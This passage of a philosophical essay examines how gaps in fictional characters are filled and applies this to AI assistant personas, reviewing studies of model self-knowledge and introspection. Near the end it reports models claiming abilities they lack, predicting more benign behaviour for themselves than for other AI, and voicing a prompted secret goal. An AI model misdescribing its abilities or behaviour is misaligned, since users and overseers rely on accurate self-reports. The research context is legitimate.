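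| Round earth, with the mariners | 4 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Both groups move the two worlds with mariners to the top, but the original audience ranks the flat-earth world first and modern readers rank the round-earth world first. This is awkward for Badura and Berto, because they replace Lewis's community of origin with the *community of interpretation*, the people interpreting the work. If those people are modern readers who rely on their own beliefs, the precipice disappears from the story.

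They do offer a way to keep it. Before interpreters begin, they may rearrange the worlds to fit genre conventions or the original community's beliefs, and they may refuse to import that community's moral judgements. The mariners' precipice is then real in the story, and Shlomi is not inferior. But interpreters have to judge which of the old beliefs to bring in, and the theory includes no method for doing so.

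The members of a community also have different rankings, and Badura and Berto need to combine them into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Badura and Berto give up this condition and order the members by authority, so that a member's preferences count only where everyone higher up is indifferent. If the author comes first and literary experts follow, Kurt's convictions override those of Nazi Germany. The drawback is that the community's shared beliefs no longer matter on any question where the author has a view.

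Badura and Berto add that where interpreters disagree, the matter is undecided in the story. That doesn't follow from their ordering, because the higher-ranked of two interpreters always prevails. A question stays open only if nobody in the community prefers either answer.

They also add *impossible worlds*, in which a contradiction can be true without everything else being true as well. In 1983, Lewis proposed dividing inconsistent stories into their largest consistent pieces, then counting as true either whatever is true in at least one piece or only what is true in all of them. This works for Watson's war wound, which is in different parts of his body in different Doyle stories. It fails for Graham Priest's story "Sylvan's Box", whose narrator opens a box that is empty and also has a small wooden figurine fixed to its base. No consistent piece of the story contains such a box, yet the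 plot depends on it. Impossible worlds allow the box to be both empty and occupied without making it true that the narrator is levitating. They also help with the community that has contradictory beliefs about the sea, because there are impossible worlds where all of those beliefs are true.

Badura and Berto leave one dilemma unresolved. If interpreters fix what is true in a story, this doesn't fit the experience of reading, in which we seem to discover what is true. If the truths exist before anyone interprets the story, it is hard to see how anyone could know them when a rival interpretation has equally good support.

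### The stump behind the bush

So far shared belief has determined only implied truths. Semeijn explores what happens if it determines primary truths too. In the example, two boys, Gregory and Eric, play a game in which they agree that tree stumps are bears. On Walton's theory, a stump hidden behind a bush is a bear in their game even if neither boy ever finds it. Semeijn then adds ducklings that are about to waddle through the garden, and the boys have to paralyse every bear first by touching it. They touch all the stumps they can see, congratulate each other and stop playing. On Walton's theory, the hidden bear then slaughters the ducklings, and the boys never learn of it. Semeijn reports that a few theorists are comfortable with this result but most people are unsure.

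Semeijn's alternative is that the boys are to imagine a bear only where it is *common belief* between them that there is a stump. Each must believe there is a stump, each must believe that both believe it, and so on without end. Suppose both boys notice the hidden stump but ignore it. Even if Gregory saw Eric notice it, the stump is not common belief until they acknowledge it openly, so until then there is no bear behind the bush in their game.

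If the players acknowledge the stump halfway through the game, they will say that a bear was there all along. Semeijn accepts this and concludes that truth in a game can change retroactively. Storytellers do something similar when they describe the hero as an only child and later reveal a secret sibling.

The proposal has more trouble with larger groups. If twelve children play and only Gregory doesn't notice the stump, there is no common belief about it, so strictly there is no bear. Semeijn can avoid this by requiring only that most players share the belief. But under that rule, if a printing error stuck together the pages of *The Hobbit* that establish that Fíli and Kíli are brothers, and did so in most copies, they would no longer be brothers in the story. For books, Semeijn therefore thinks it better to follow Walton and count only games based on the whole text. The same answer suits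 the written part of a persona's specification. What the developer's document says about the Assistant is true of the Assistant even if most users have never read the document.

### What the storyteller conveys without saying it

Franzén argues in *Fictional truth* that the mariners don't threaten the Reality Principle, because critics define primary truths too narrowly. Franzén includes everything the text *communicates*. On a simplified version of Paul Grice's account of communication, that is whatever the author intends the audience to accept as true in the story by recognizing that intention. If Doyle wrote that Watson had fifteen pounds in his pocket, readers would conclude that he had no more than fifteen, although the sentence would still be true if he had twenty.

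Franzén uses this to answer another of Walton's objections. Near the end of Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, a newspaper headline reports the suicide of a lady passenger from a cross-Channel boat. Readers know that she is Mrs Verloc, who has killed her husband and fears the gallows. Walton objected that if the events had been real, the headline might well have been about someone else, so the Reality Principle can't explain the readers' certainty. Franzén replies that anyone who told us this as a true story would also mean us to conclude that the passenger was Mrs Verloc, since they would otherwise have no reason to mention the headline. Her suicide is therefore already among the primary truths.

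The same goes for the precipice. Walton describes everyone as taking it to be implied. If so, the flat earth is a primary truth, and anyone applying the Reality Principle has to hold it fixed when working out what else is true in the story. If the storyteller did not imply the precipice, Franzén sees no reason to deny that the earth in the story is round.

Franzén anticipates the complaint that this is cheating, and answers that in factual conversation, too, people communicate more than they say. We still need the Reality Principle to explain why it is true that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo, since Doyle neither states nor implies it.

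The reply works for the case as Walton tells it, because his storyteller has thought about the danger and decided that he needn't mention it. But suppose a second storyteller in the same culture tells the tale in the same words while thinking only about the crew's quarrels. The edge of the sea never occurs to him, so he doesn't intend to convey it. On Franzén's account, the earth is then flat in the first storyteller's tale and round in the second's, even though both audiences picture the same precipice.

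Franzén could say that people can intend something without thinking of it. If someone asked the second storyteller, he would say that of course there is an edge. But if someone had asked Doyle about the stations, he would presumably have said that of course Baker Street is nearer to Paddington, and Franzén needs this to be something Doyle did *not* communicate. If being ready to say "of course" were enough, the primary truths would include nearly everything the community overtly believes. The Reality Principle would survive, but it would give the same results as the Mutual Belief Principle wherever the community shared a false belief, and different results only where the community had no view.

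How much this matters depends on the story. Badura and Berto suggest that if a medieval tale's audience believed that the sun goes round the earth, we may want to count this as true in the tale. Suppose the tale is about two lovers who part at sunrise. A reader who assumes that the earth turns misses nothing about the lovers, so Franzén can easily accept that it turns in the tale. But in the second storyteller's tale, the listeners admire the mariners for facing a danger that wouldn't exist if the earth were round.

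Relying on shared belief also gives awkward results. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, it isn't true in *Crime and Punishment* that a bacterium caused Katerina Ivanovna's illness, because no one had discovered the bacterium when the novel was written. Lewis never chose between his analyses. According to García-Carpintero, he thought each captured how some people talk about fiction.

Developers resemble the second storyteller more than the first. Someone who writes that the Assistant is a patient tutor has probably never considered whether it went to school. So even if we add to the specification everything the developer meant to convey, we fill few of the persona's gaps. How we fill the rest depends on whether we go by the facts about software or by what people commonly believe about tutors and machines.

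## The Turn of the Screw, dragons and what an author intends

Neither the facts nor common belief fills every gap in a story the way readers do. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* (1898), a young governess becomes convinced that the ghosts of a man called Quint and his lover threaten the children in her care. Critics have argued ever since about whether the house is haunted or the governess is mentally ill. The text fits both a world with ghosts and a world where a disturbed woman imagines them. The Reality Principle favours the second because it is more like our world, which has people with delusions but, as far as we know, no ghosts. Yet James intended a ghost story about demonic possession, as Friend points out. The reading in which the governess is deluded and sexually repressed is Freudian.

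The philosopher Gregory Currie raised this objection in 1986, in an article with the same title as Franzén's, *Fictional truth*. Currie thinks our opinion about ghosts shouldn't decide how we interpret James, since someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can still read the book as a ghost story.

Franzén replies that the two readings start from different primary truths. In the book's frame story, a man reads aloud from an account the governess wrote. Readers who trust her count what she reports as primary, so the story has ghosts. Readers who distrust her count only the fact that she reported it, and the Reality Principle then implies that she is deluded. This reconciles the principle with both readings. But as with Watson and the snake, readers have to decide whom to trust before they can apply the principle, so they can't use it to settle whether the house is haunted.

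Lewis's Analysis 2, which relies on common belief, also leaves both readings open, because according to Currie, Victorian beliefs were reasonably tolerant of ghosts. If the book is a ghost story because James meant it to be one, we need the *intention principle*, under which an implied truth is whatever the author meant the audience to take as true. For a persona, the developer takes the author's place. Philosophers who appeal to intention disagree about whether the relevant author is the real one, and about what happens when the text doesn't reveal the intention.

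### An author the reader reconstructs

Currie argues that truth in fiction behaves more like belief than like truth. People have no belief either way about many things, and they don't believe everything that follows from what they believe. They can also believe that one of two things is so without believing either in particular. Stories are similar. It may be true in James's story that the governess is either mad or seeing ghosts, without its being true that she is mad or true that she is seeing ghosts. Currie therefore defines truth in fiction in terms of belief:

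"In fiction F, P" is true if and only if an informed reader who took F to be sincere assertion could reasonably infer that its author believed P.

The informed reader knows the text and what people in the author's community commonly believed, but nothing else about the author. Doyle's actual beliefs are irrelevant, since he didn't believe that Holmes existed. In a 1990 book, Currie attributed the relevant beliefs to a *fictional author*, a reliable teller whom readers imagine as the source of the story. In "The Speckled Band", a teller who thought that Holmes had bungled the case would surely have mentioned it. The teller therefore believes that the snake climbed the rope, which makes it true in the story.

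The fictional author's beliefs needn't be as conventional as the text allows. Currie suggests that if a text shows that its author believes in dragons, it may be reasonable to infer that the author believes in unicorns too. He has no general rule for such inferences but expects readers to agree about most of them.

This account handles the two storytellers better than Franzén's does. They tell the mariners' tale in the same words but with different things in mind. For Currie, the same things are true in two texts if they have the same words and come from communities with the same common beliefs, so both tales have a precipice.

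However, it doesn't establish that the ghosts in James's story are real. If the text makes it equally reasonable to attribute to the teller the belief that they are real or the belief that they aren't, the question stays open, and Currie denies that James's actual intention can settle it.

Kathleen Stock appeals to the actual author instead, a view García-Carpintero calls *actual intentionalism*. On this view, James's intention can settle whether the house is haunted. One of Stock's examples is the red, womb-like room in Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre*, from which critics infer that losing her mother early affected Jane deeply. The Reality Principle doesn't support this inference if only the literal text is primary, because the colour of a real room isn't evidence of its occupant's grief. The inference makes sense only if someone chose the colour to suggest something. Franzén accepts the example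 but counts what an author communicates by such hints as a primary truth.

In *Fiction-Making as a Gricean Illocutionary Type*, García-Carpintero makes a similar point with a very short story by Julio Cortázar, "Continuity of Parks". A landowner sits in a green velvet armchair, reading a novel about two lovers who plan a murder. At the end of the novel, the male lover creeps into a house with a knife and finds someone reading a novel in a green velvet armchair. Experienced readers realize at once that the landowner is the victim.

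If a reliable person told us all this as fact, we would put the matching armchairs down to coincidence, because someone reading about his own murder as it happens is extremely unlikely. Lewis's analyses and Currie's definition both depend on what we should conclude from a factual report, so they don't make it true that the landowner is the victim. Readers conclude that he is because they know Cortázar invented the story and presumably had a reason to repeat the armchair.

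García-Carpintero's own principle is therefore about what authors try to get across:

"In fiction F, P" is true if and only if F's creator intends, by means of features of F that the intended audience can recognize, to put that audience in a position to make believe P.

García-Carpintero thinks that this principle entails the Reality Principle and the Mutual Belief Principle in the cases they suit, because authors rely on readers to use facts and shared beliefs. He later treats James's story as having more than one correct reading, so readers may imagine the ghosts as real or as delusions. Lestrade's blood type is different, because readers have no good reason to imagine any particular answer.

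### Intentions that fail

The standard objection to appeals to intention is that authors can fail to do what they intend. The critics W. Wimsatt and M. Beardsley called judging a poem by what the poet intended the "intentional fallacy". Currie imagines letters proving that Doyle always planned to reveal, in a final story he never wrote, that Holmes was a Martian changeling. Holmes would still not be a Martian in the stories we have.

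Currie's definition gives this result because nobody could infer the plan from the text and the common beliefs of the time. García-Carpintero gets the same result by counting only *communicative* intentions, which are meant to succeed by being recognized. Even if Cortázar wanted readers to imagine that clairvoyant Cubans wrote the landowner's novel, this isn't true in the story, because nothing in it would let readers recognize that intention.

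Authors sometimes comment on their stories after publication. In 2016 Noma Dumezweni, who is black, played Hermione in a play based on the Harry Potter books, and J. K. Rowling wrote on Twitter that the books had never specified white skin. Bourne and Caddick Bourne deny that such remarks reveal hidden truths about a story. They suggest that Hermione may have been white by default while readers ignored other possibilities. The casting and the discussion around it made those possibilities hard to ignore, so the books now leave her colour open.

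An author can also put something into a story by accident. García-Carpintero imagines an unskilled writer who wants to leave a murder unsolved but whose clues establish that the night porter did it. Readers will say that the porter is the killer, though the writer never intended it. García-Carpintero replies that the writer did intend it in a general way, by relying on the usual practice of working out a mystery from its clues. The writer should agree once someone points out what the clues imply.

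But the writer also specifically intended the case to stay unsolved. To explain why the general intention takes priority, García-Carpintero uses an example from the philosopher David Kaplan. A speaker points at a picture on the wall and says that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the century. He thinks it is the portrait of Rudolf Carnap that used to hang there, but it is a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president. He intends to refer to Carnap's portrait and to whatever he is pointing at. His listeners can recognize only the second intention from his gesture, so his words are about Agnew's picture. Similarly, the mystery's readers can recognize the writer's reliance on clues but not the wish to leave the case open.

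This is a good reply, but it means that intention explains less about how gaps are filled. If an author has a general intention that readers fill gaps in the usual way, we still need to know what the usual way is, and we can't learn that from the intention. The same problem arises when a developer wants an assistant to be "natural" about anything the specification omits.

If a writer is too unskilled to count as relying on the practice at all, however, García-Carpintero treats the result like a fine story that monkeys typed by accident, which people can treat as fiction although it isn't. His account therefore requires an author, while Walton's allows for a story that cracks in a rock happen to spell out.

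Friend objects that relying on the author's intentions rules out interpretations that should stay open. In Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, the escaped slave Jim ends up as a comic figure from a minstrel show. Twain apparently meant his audience to laugh, but readers today may imagine Jim suffering beneath the comedy, and Friend thinks no theory should rule this out in advance. Friend's example from Voltaire's *Candide* is less convincing. Voltaire used the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 to attack the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds. Friend suggests that worse earthquakes in later centuries may be relevant to how we evaluate his argument, though Voltaire could not have intended anything about them. They do seem relevant, but they can support his argument about the actual world without being part of what is true in *Candide*.

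### Why Scrulch breathes fire

James's novel may also have affected what is true in other writers' stories. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that adult audiences seldom ignore the possibility that an apparent haunting is a delusion, because they now know that possibility so well. Writers therefore find it harder than before to make a character's ghosts real simply by not raising doubts about them.

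Lewis had noticed in 1978 that some truths seem to carry over between parts of a story and between stories. In Bertolt Brecht's *Threepenny Opera*, every character put to the test proves treacherous. A street singer sings the ballad of Mack the Knife and leaves without betraying anyone. Lewis saw a fairly good reason to call him treacherous too, because people in this opera are. Yet real people aren't so treacherous, and Brecht's public didn't think they were.

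Lewis also gives an example of carry-over between stories. He imagines writing a typical tale about a princess, a knight and the dragon Scrulch without ever mentioning that Scrulch breathes fire. Readers will assume that he does, because dragons in such stories do. Facts about animals don't explain the assumption, since no actual animal breathes fire, and common belief doesn't either, since nobody believes that any does. Nor does the definition of "dragon" explain it, because Lewis supposes that he never uses the word and only gives Scrulch all the other usual attributes of one.

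Fire-breathing is a *genre convention*, a trait that carries over from other stories of the same kind. Franzén quotes Richard Woodward's example of the zombie that cannot run. In traditional zombie films, the dead stumble towards their victims. Their inability to run is never explicit, but some enthusiasts refuse to count stories with running zombies as proper zombie stories.

Currie thinks Scrulch breathes fire in the story because of what the fictional author believes. Readers infer from the description that this author believes Scrulch is a dragon. They also know people commonly believe that if something were a dragon, it would breathe fire, so they attribute that belief to the fictional author too. This seems right, but people believe that about dragons because of other stories, so Currie's answer depends on carry-over without explaining it.

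Franzén defends the Reality Principle by accepting the conditional that if there had been dragons, they would have breathed fire. Franzén predicts that anyone who rejects this conditional won't take for granted that a dragon in a story breathes fire unless the text hints at it. That prediction is doubtful, because a biologist might be sure that a real winged reptile would not breathe fire, even if we called it a dragon, and still assume that the fictional dragon Scrulch does.

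As a fallback, Franzén imagines a community whose laws require every story to declare its genre, and where everyone knows by heart a list of what is true in each genre. Conventions would obviously matter there, and Franzén would count them among the primary truths. If our own conventions work like that, we can count them as primary truths too. The Reality Principle is then compatible with Scrulch breathing fire, but this is true in the story because of the list, not because of any resemblance to the actual world.

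In the 1983 postscript, Lewis offered a more informative explanation. Audiences pretend to learn history from storytellers, and real students of history combine several sources. So we should combine everything that the dragon stories in the same game have told us. Call all of this D. Then:

Scrulch breathes fire if and only if, among the worlds where D is honest history, some world where he breathes fire is closer to ours than any world where he doesn't.

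It doesn't matter how little information about fire comes from the tale of Scrulch itself. Lewis doesn't argue that the worlds where Scrulch breathes fire are closer, but they plausibly are if all the other dragons in D breathe fire, because a Scrulch that didn't would be an unexplained exception. Harry Potter's teeth are a harder case, since some real young people do have false teeth.

The sources can include different authors and even newspapers. If we learn about famous mysteries from Doyle, Agatha Christie and the press together, Lewis thinks it arguable that Holmes could have solved Christie's A.B.C. murders sooner than Hercule Poirot did, and that he would not have needed tapes to catch President Nixon.

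Lewis gives no rule for deciding which stories belong to the same game. The zombies in *The Return of the Living Dead* run, deliberately breaking the convention that zombies can't. A historian who combined that film with the traditional ones would conclude that some zombies can run and others can't, and would have no firm view about the zombies in a new film that doesn't show whether they can. To keep the convention, we have to exclude stories with running zombies. Similarly, if Doyle's and Christie's stories always belonged to one game, Poirot would exist in the world of "The Speckled Band", which few readers of Doyle would accept. Lewis could answer that Poirot exists only in the larger game, but we would still need to know which game a question is about.

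Conventions also cover only a small part of what readers assume. In the Grimms' "The Frog Prince", a princess promises to love a frog, who fetches her golden ball from a well, and then she runs away. The conventions of fairy tales explain why the frog can talk. But as Friend notes, the text doesn't explain why the frog can reach the ball and the princess can't, or why she runs, and readers work this out from what they know about real frogs and people.

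Genre can also affect what readers expect to happen next, which is separate from what is already true in the story. Readers who know detective novels suspect the least likely character. Currie points out that this would be ridiculous if they were reading the novel as a report of real events. They are predicting what the writer will do, and their expecting a surprise doesn't make any character guilty.

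An assistant could also acquire traits by carry-over, perhaps from the villainous computers of science fiction. To predict which traits, we would need to know which stories its situation resembles, and we could not learn that from facts about software.

### Whether one principle could cover every fiction

Walton concluded that no single principle, and no short list of principles, determines what is true in every fiction. Friend and García-Carpintero agree that our ways of interpreting stories are too unsystematic for one rule. García-Carpintero adds that a clever author could take any supposedly complete list of methods and write a story that relies on a method missing from it, and that most informed readers would still accept what the story conveyed. He keeps his own principle vague to allow for this, and leaves the specific methods to critics.

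The examples support Walton. A dragon's fire-breathing depends on other stories, the landowner's murder depends on Cortázar's purpose, and the bacterium in *Crime and Punishment* depends on a fact Dostoevsky didn't know. But a theorist who can choose the principle after seeing the answer can explain any answer. Walton's position can predict something only if we have reasons for choosing a principle that don't depend on the result we want.

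For Friend, the only reason to draw on a society's beliefs is that we can't adequately understand some part of the story without them. By this standard, the mariners' tale needs a flat earth, but the tale of the medieval lovers doesn't need a sun that circles the earth. Bourne and Caddick Bourne instead look for a system in what people in conversation can expect one another to take for granted. For example, readers assume that a character's parents are biological, perhaps partly because an adoption tends to matter to the plot when a story mentions it. This explains some defaults that the facts and common belief don't, but Bourne and Caddick Bourne don't claim that it is a complete theory.

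If Walton is right, different sources may also fill different gaps in a persona, so we could not assume that whatever explains an assistant's answer about its memory also explains its favourite season.

### Counting only what is explicit

All these positions assume that stories have implied truths. D'Alessandro, in *Explicitism about Truth in Fiction*, denies this. According to *explicitism*, nothing is true in a fiction unless its text states it or it follows logically from what the text states. Some statements in the text are false in the story, since narrators can lie or make mistakes, but no background information adds further truths.

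D'Alessandro's argument is about sequels. In *The Hobbit*, Bilbo finds a ring that makes him invisible. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Tolkien revealed that it was the One Ring, an ancient and powerful artifact, and this became true of the ring in *The Hobbit* as well. A sequel could be far stranger. Tolstoy might have revealed that conspirators from the Andromeda galaxy arranged the marriage of Pierre and Natasha in *War and Peace*, and Doyle might have given Holmes a third nostril. The argument then has three steps:

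1. For anything that a story neither states nor denies, a possible sequel could make it false without making the whole inconsistent.
2. If it could be false without inconsistency, it isn't already true in the story.
3. So nothing that the story leaves unstated is true in it.

D'Alessandro uses Jeff Lindsay's Dexter series as a counterexample to the idea that genre limits what can count as a sequel, which would mean that a realistic novel can't have a sequel about aliens. The first two Dexter books are naturalistic crime thrillers, but the third introduces the pagan god Moloch, and nobody denies that it belongs to the series.

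D'Alessandro agrees that readers would be wrong to refuse to imagine Holmes with two nostrils. Doyle presumably pictured him that way and wanted readers to do the same, and readers cooperate because no author could write everything down. But a reasonable assumption can still turn out to be false, and authors often surprise readers by encouraging one and later overturning it.

The second step is the weak one. García-Carpintero objects that the mere possibility of a later disavowal doesn't make something untrue now. D'Alessandro's own example supports this objection. On D'Alessandro's account, it became true in *The Hobbit* that Bilbo had found the One Ring only once Tolkien had written the later book. If a sequel can make something true, it can presumably also make something stop being true. So the possibility of a sequel that gives Holmes a third nostril shows only that it might stop being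 true that he has two.

Explicitism also has trouble with Cortázar's story, which never states its most important event, the murder of the landowner. D'Alessandro could accept that readers ought to imagine the murder, but denying that it is true in the story is odd, because anyone who misses it has misunderstood the plot.

D'Alessandro recognizes that a sequel could also make any particular explicit statement false, by revealing that the narrator of the first book had been hallucinating. By the same reasoning, it isn't even true in the stories that Holmes is a detective. D'Alessandro is tempted to accept that there are no truths in fiction beyond those of logic, though most people would take this as proof that the argument goes wrong somewhere. D'Alessandro's reason is that what is true according to a source should stay true when more information is added. If someone tells you that they like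 pears, are hungry and have a pear, you may expect them to eat it, but it isn't true according to their testimony that they will, because they might add that the pear is mouldy. D'Alessandro suspects that everything we conclude from a story is provisional in the same way.

Explicitism is more attractive for personas than for novels, because developers replace their specifications. If the current one doesn't mention seasons, the next could make winter the Assistant's favourite without contradicting it. An explicitist would conclude that the Assistant has no favourite season yet, whatever it tells users. But D'Alessandro still allows readers to suppose things that the text doesn't state, guided by what its author probably had in mind. Calling the answer "autumn" a supposition rather than a truth about the persona doesn't explain why the assistant gave it.

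## How sampled answers can show which background is at work

When an assistant answers a question about an unspecified trait, we can ask both what is true of the persona and what caused the model to give that answer. Suppose an assistant with no memory of past chats tells a user that it can't recall last week's chat. The answer is true, but the model may have given it only because earlier chatbots wrote the same thing in transcripts in its pretraining data. In that case it might say the same even if it had a memory. A principle for filling gaps can therefore be right about one question and wrong about the other. Philosophers of fiction mostly argued about what is true of a character, whereas repeated sampling gives evidence about what caused the model's answer.

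### The three principles restated for a persona

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the persona's primary truths, meaning everything its specification directly establishes, and let q be a trait the specification leaves open. The symbol □→ again means "if … were the case, … would be the case".

**Reality Principle:** q is true of the persona if and only if (s₁ and … and sₙ) □→ q

**Mutual Belief Principle:** q is true of the persona if and only if the relevant community mutually believes that (s₁ and … and sₙ) □→ q

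**Intention principle:** q is true of the persona if and only if the developer meant users to take q as true of it

The first formula is often simpler to apply to an assistant than to Holmes, who doesn't exist in our world. If everything in an assistant's specification is true of the real system, our world is the closest one where the primary truths hold. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, q is then true of the persona exactly when it is true of the system. But some specifications depart from the facts. If a company's system prompt describes a tutor called Ada with thirty years in the classroom, we have to ask what else would be true if there were such a tutor. She would presumably have gone to school.

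The second formula requires a community, and it isn't obvious which community that is for a persona. The third leaves many gaps unfilled, because developers never consider most traits.

Each principle has a matching causal explanation of the model's answers. A model might answer q because q is true, because the people who wrote its corpus believe q, or because the developer intended it. Someone can accept one of these explanations and still reject the matching principle. For example, the common belief that AI remembers every chat might lead an assistant to tell users that it does. Shared belief would then explain the answer, but a user who wants to know what the software stores should still go by the Reality Principle.

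In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports. The word "I" must refer to the system that produced the statement, and the reported state must have played a part in producing it. A tape of someone saying that it is raining fails the second condition, because it can be right about today's weather only by luck. An assistant's true statements about itself may also be true only by luck. Sampling can help show what the answers depend on, but it cannot show which principle is right about what is true of the persona.

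### How facts, beliefs and intentions reach an answer

A fact about an assistant can influence its answers only if it reaches the model. It can seemingly do so in four ways, through true text, training signals, the context and self-knowledge.

The pretraining corpus includes accurate research papers and technical documentation, from which a model can learn that a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers. But these texts describe language models in general, and nearly all of them are older than the model that learns from them. Training signals can be more specific, but only about traits that affect success on some task. For example, if a coding task fails whenever the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, training favours an accurate picture of the tools.

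The context is everything the model receives or has already written in the current conversation. For some facts, it is the only practical way to inform the model. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that whether an assistant can search the web depends on how a company has set it up, and the same model may have web search in one product but not another. Some users in that study asked the assistant directly what it could do, and it sometimes claimed abilities it lacked.

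Facts can also reach the context indirectly. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a dispute over whether models can detect it. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the model's reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

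Shared beliefs reach a model through text, but what people write is an imperfect guide to what they believe. Šekrst prompted OLMo 2, a small model whose developers publish its training stages, with the words "As an AI language model, I don't have". After pretraining alone, the model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013 when limited to six continuations. The low probability for "feelings" is little evidence that people think machines have feelings, because people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, and "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings" in a close stand-in for the model's corpus.

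A developer's intentions can affect an assistant's answers only through documents, training examples or the grading of replies. If the developer changes its mind and tells nobody, the answers stay the same. A model might still infer an unstated intention from the other intentions these sources reveal, much as an employee guesses what an employer would want.

### Whether a model can know about itself

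The best argument for self-knowledge starts from how well a role fits the model's actual abilities and surroundings. A language model that plays John F. Kennedy can't telephone his wife, sign a cheque or walk across a room, as Kennedy could. It can also write Python and most of the world's major languages, which doesn't fit what anyone knows about Kennedy. The role of an AI assistant fits much better, because there really are users, code interpreters and files. If a developer told a model it was Kennedy and then trained it on many coding tasks, the developer would probably find it hard to produce a system that took itself for a president in the 1960s.

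On this view, the developer's description is only one source of evidence about what the model is. The model also has true text about language models, the results of its own actions and perhaps its own internal states. Together these favour an accurate, coherent and simple self-description, but only where evidence exists. A preference for autumn, for example, doesn't affect whether the Assistant succeeds at any task, so the developer or the corpus can supply that trait.

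This is a good argument that an assistant will come to describe itself as an AI. It is less convincing about traits that distinguish one assistant from another, because accurate beliefs about AI assistants in general would fit most of the same evidence. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) tested this distinction on twelve model set-ups. They measured how each model behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often it gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, and asked it to predict its own rates.

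When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour hardly correlated with what they did (r = 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, and the average of what *other* models predicted about themselves reached 0.35. The largest models tested were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

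Other studies are more favourable, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. However, when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's verdicts matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' verdicts did. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts and doesn't think it shows awareness of how the model processes anything.

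Lindsey also tested introspection more directly, by adding the numerical pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes detected the change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a control in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often misreported this as tampering with their internal activity. They may therefore have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

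Even reliable introspection would not fill most gaps. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model might detect a property of the reply it is computing, but not how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, because no single computation represents that rate. A single computation doesn't represent whether a company keeps a user's chats either. For questions like that, true text and the context are much more plausible sources of an answer than self-knowledge.

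### Whose beliefs a corpus holds

The writers in a pretraining corpus don't form the kind of community the Mutual Belief Principle requires, because they lived decades apart and mostly didn't know what the others believed. The nearest equivalent to a community's shared beliefs is what a typical writer would expect readers to accept, and that depends on which writers we choose.

Whether shared belief predicts a yes or a no to "Do you remember our last conversation?" depends on which community's beliefs count. If the community is everyone in the corpus, writing about people like themselves, the answer is yes, because most people remember recent conversations. If it is people who write about AI, and most of them believe AI stores everything, the answer is also yes. If it is earlier assistants, the answer is no, because they had no such memory and said so in their transcripts. Anyone testing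 the principle needs to choose the community before looking at the answers, because otherwise shared belief can explain whatever the assistant says.

There is some evidence for all three. According to *The Assistant Axis*, the default persona is an amalgam of many kinds of character, which suggests a wide community. An example from Marks and colleagues points to writers about AI. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have encouraged this answer, and think it more likely that the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining corpus. But the phrase presupposed a secret goal, so while the example is evidence of where the model found one, it doesn't show whether the model would have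 claimed to have one without that phrase.

OLMo 2's pretraining corpus includes transcripts of earlier chatbots, yet Šekrst found that the base model seldom spoke as an AI. When it did, 74% of the time the prompt had asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. It had learned to depict a machine talking about itself, but it did not take that role by default. Training on sample dialogues raised the share of replies in which it referred to itself as an AI from 1.8% to 31.1%. Post-training therefore helps determine whose beliefs matter, because it affects which of the corpus's voices the model uses.

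### Asking the same question many times

To find out which background is at work, we need a question whose answer depends on the background. "Are you a computer program?" is useless, because the answer is the same whether it comes from the facts, popular belief or the developer's intentions. We also need to write down the answers we expect from each background before we sample the persona's answers.

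Each sample should come from a fresh conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats each conversation as one respondent in a survey. The comparison is useful, but it is imperfect because all the respondents are samples from the same model.

The wording of the questions must vary too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question from the World Values Survey, and the answers sometimes changed with the spelling of "organisation" or a capital letter in "God". *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) recommends that researchers report both the final score and how consistent the answers are across wordings.

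Paraphrases can also change the question by accident. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reword an incomplete survey question. It misinterpreted the question and wrote five versions that nobody could answer with the original answer options. So the researchers included the options in their request and had a model check that each new version fitted them.

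We can then compare the rate of each answer with the predictions. A match is only a correlation, so the last step is to change one background while keeping the others fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this by varying the documents about AI in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved ones reduced it to 9%. What people write about AI can influence how an assistant behaves, at least in models of that size.

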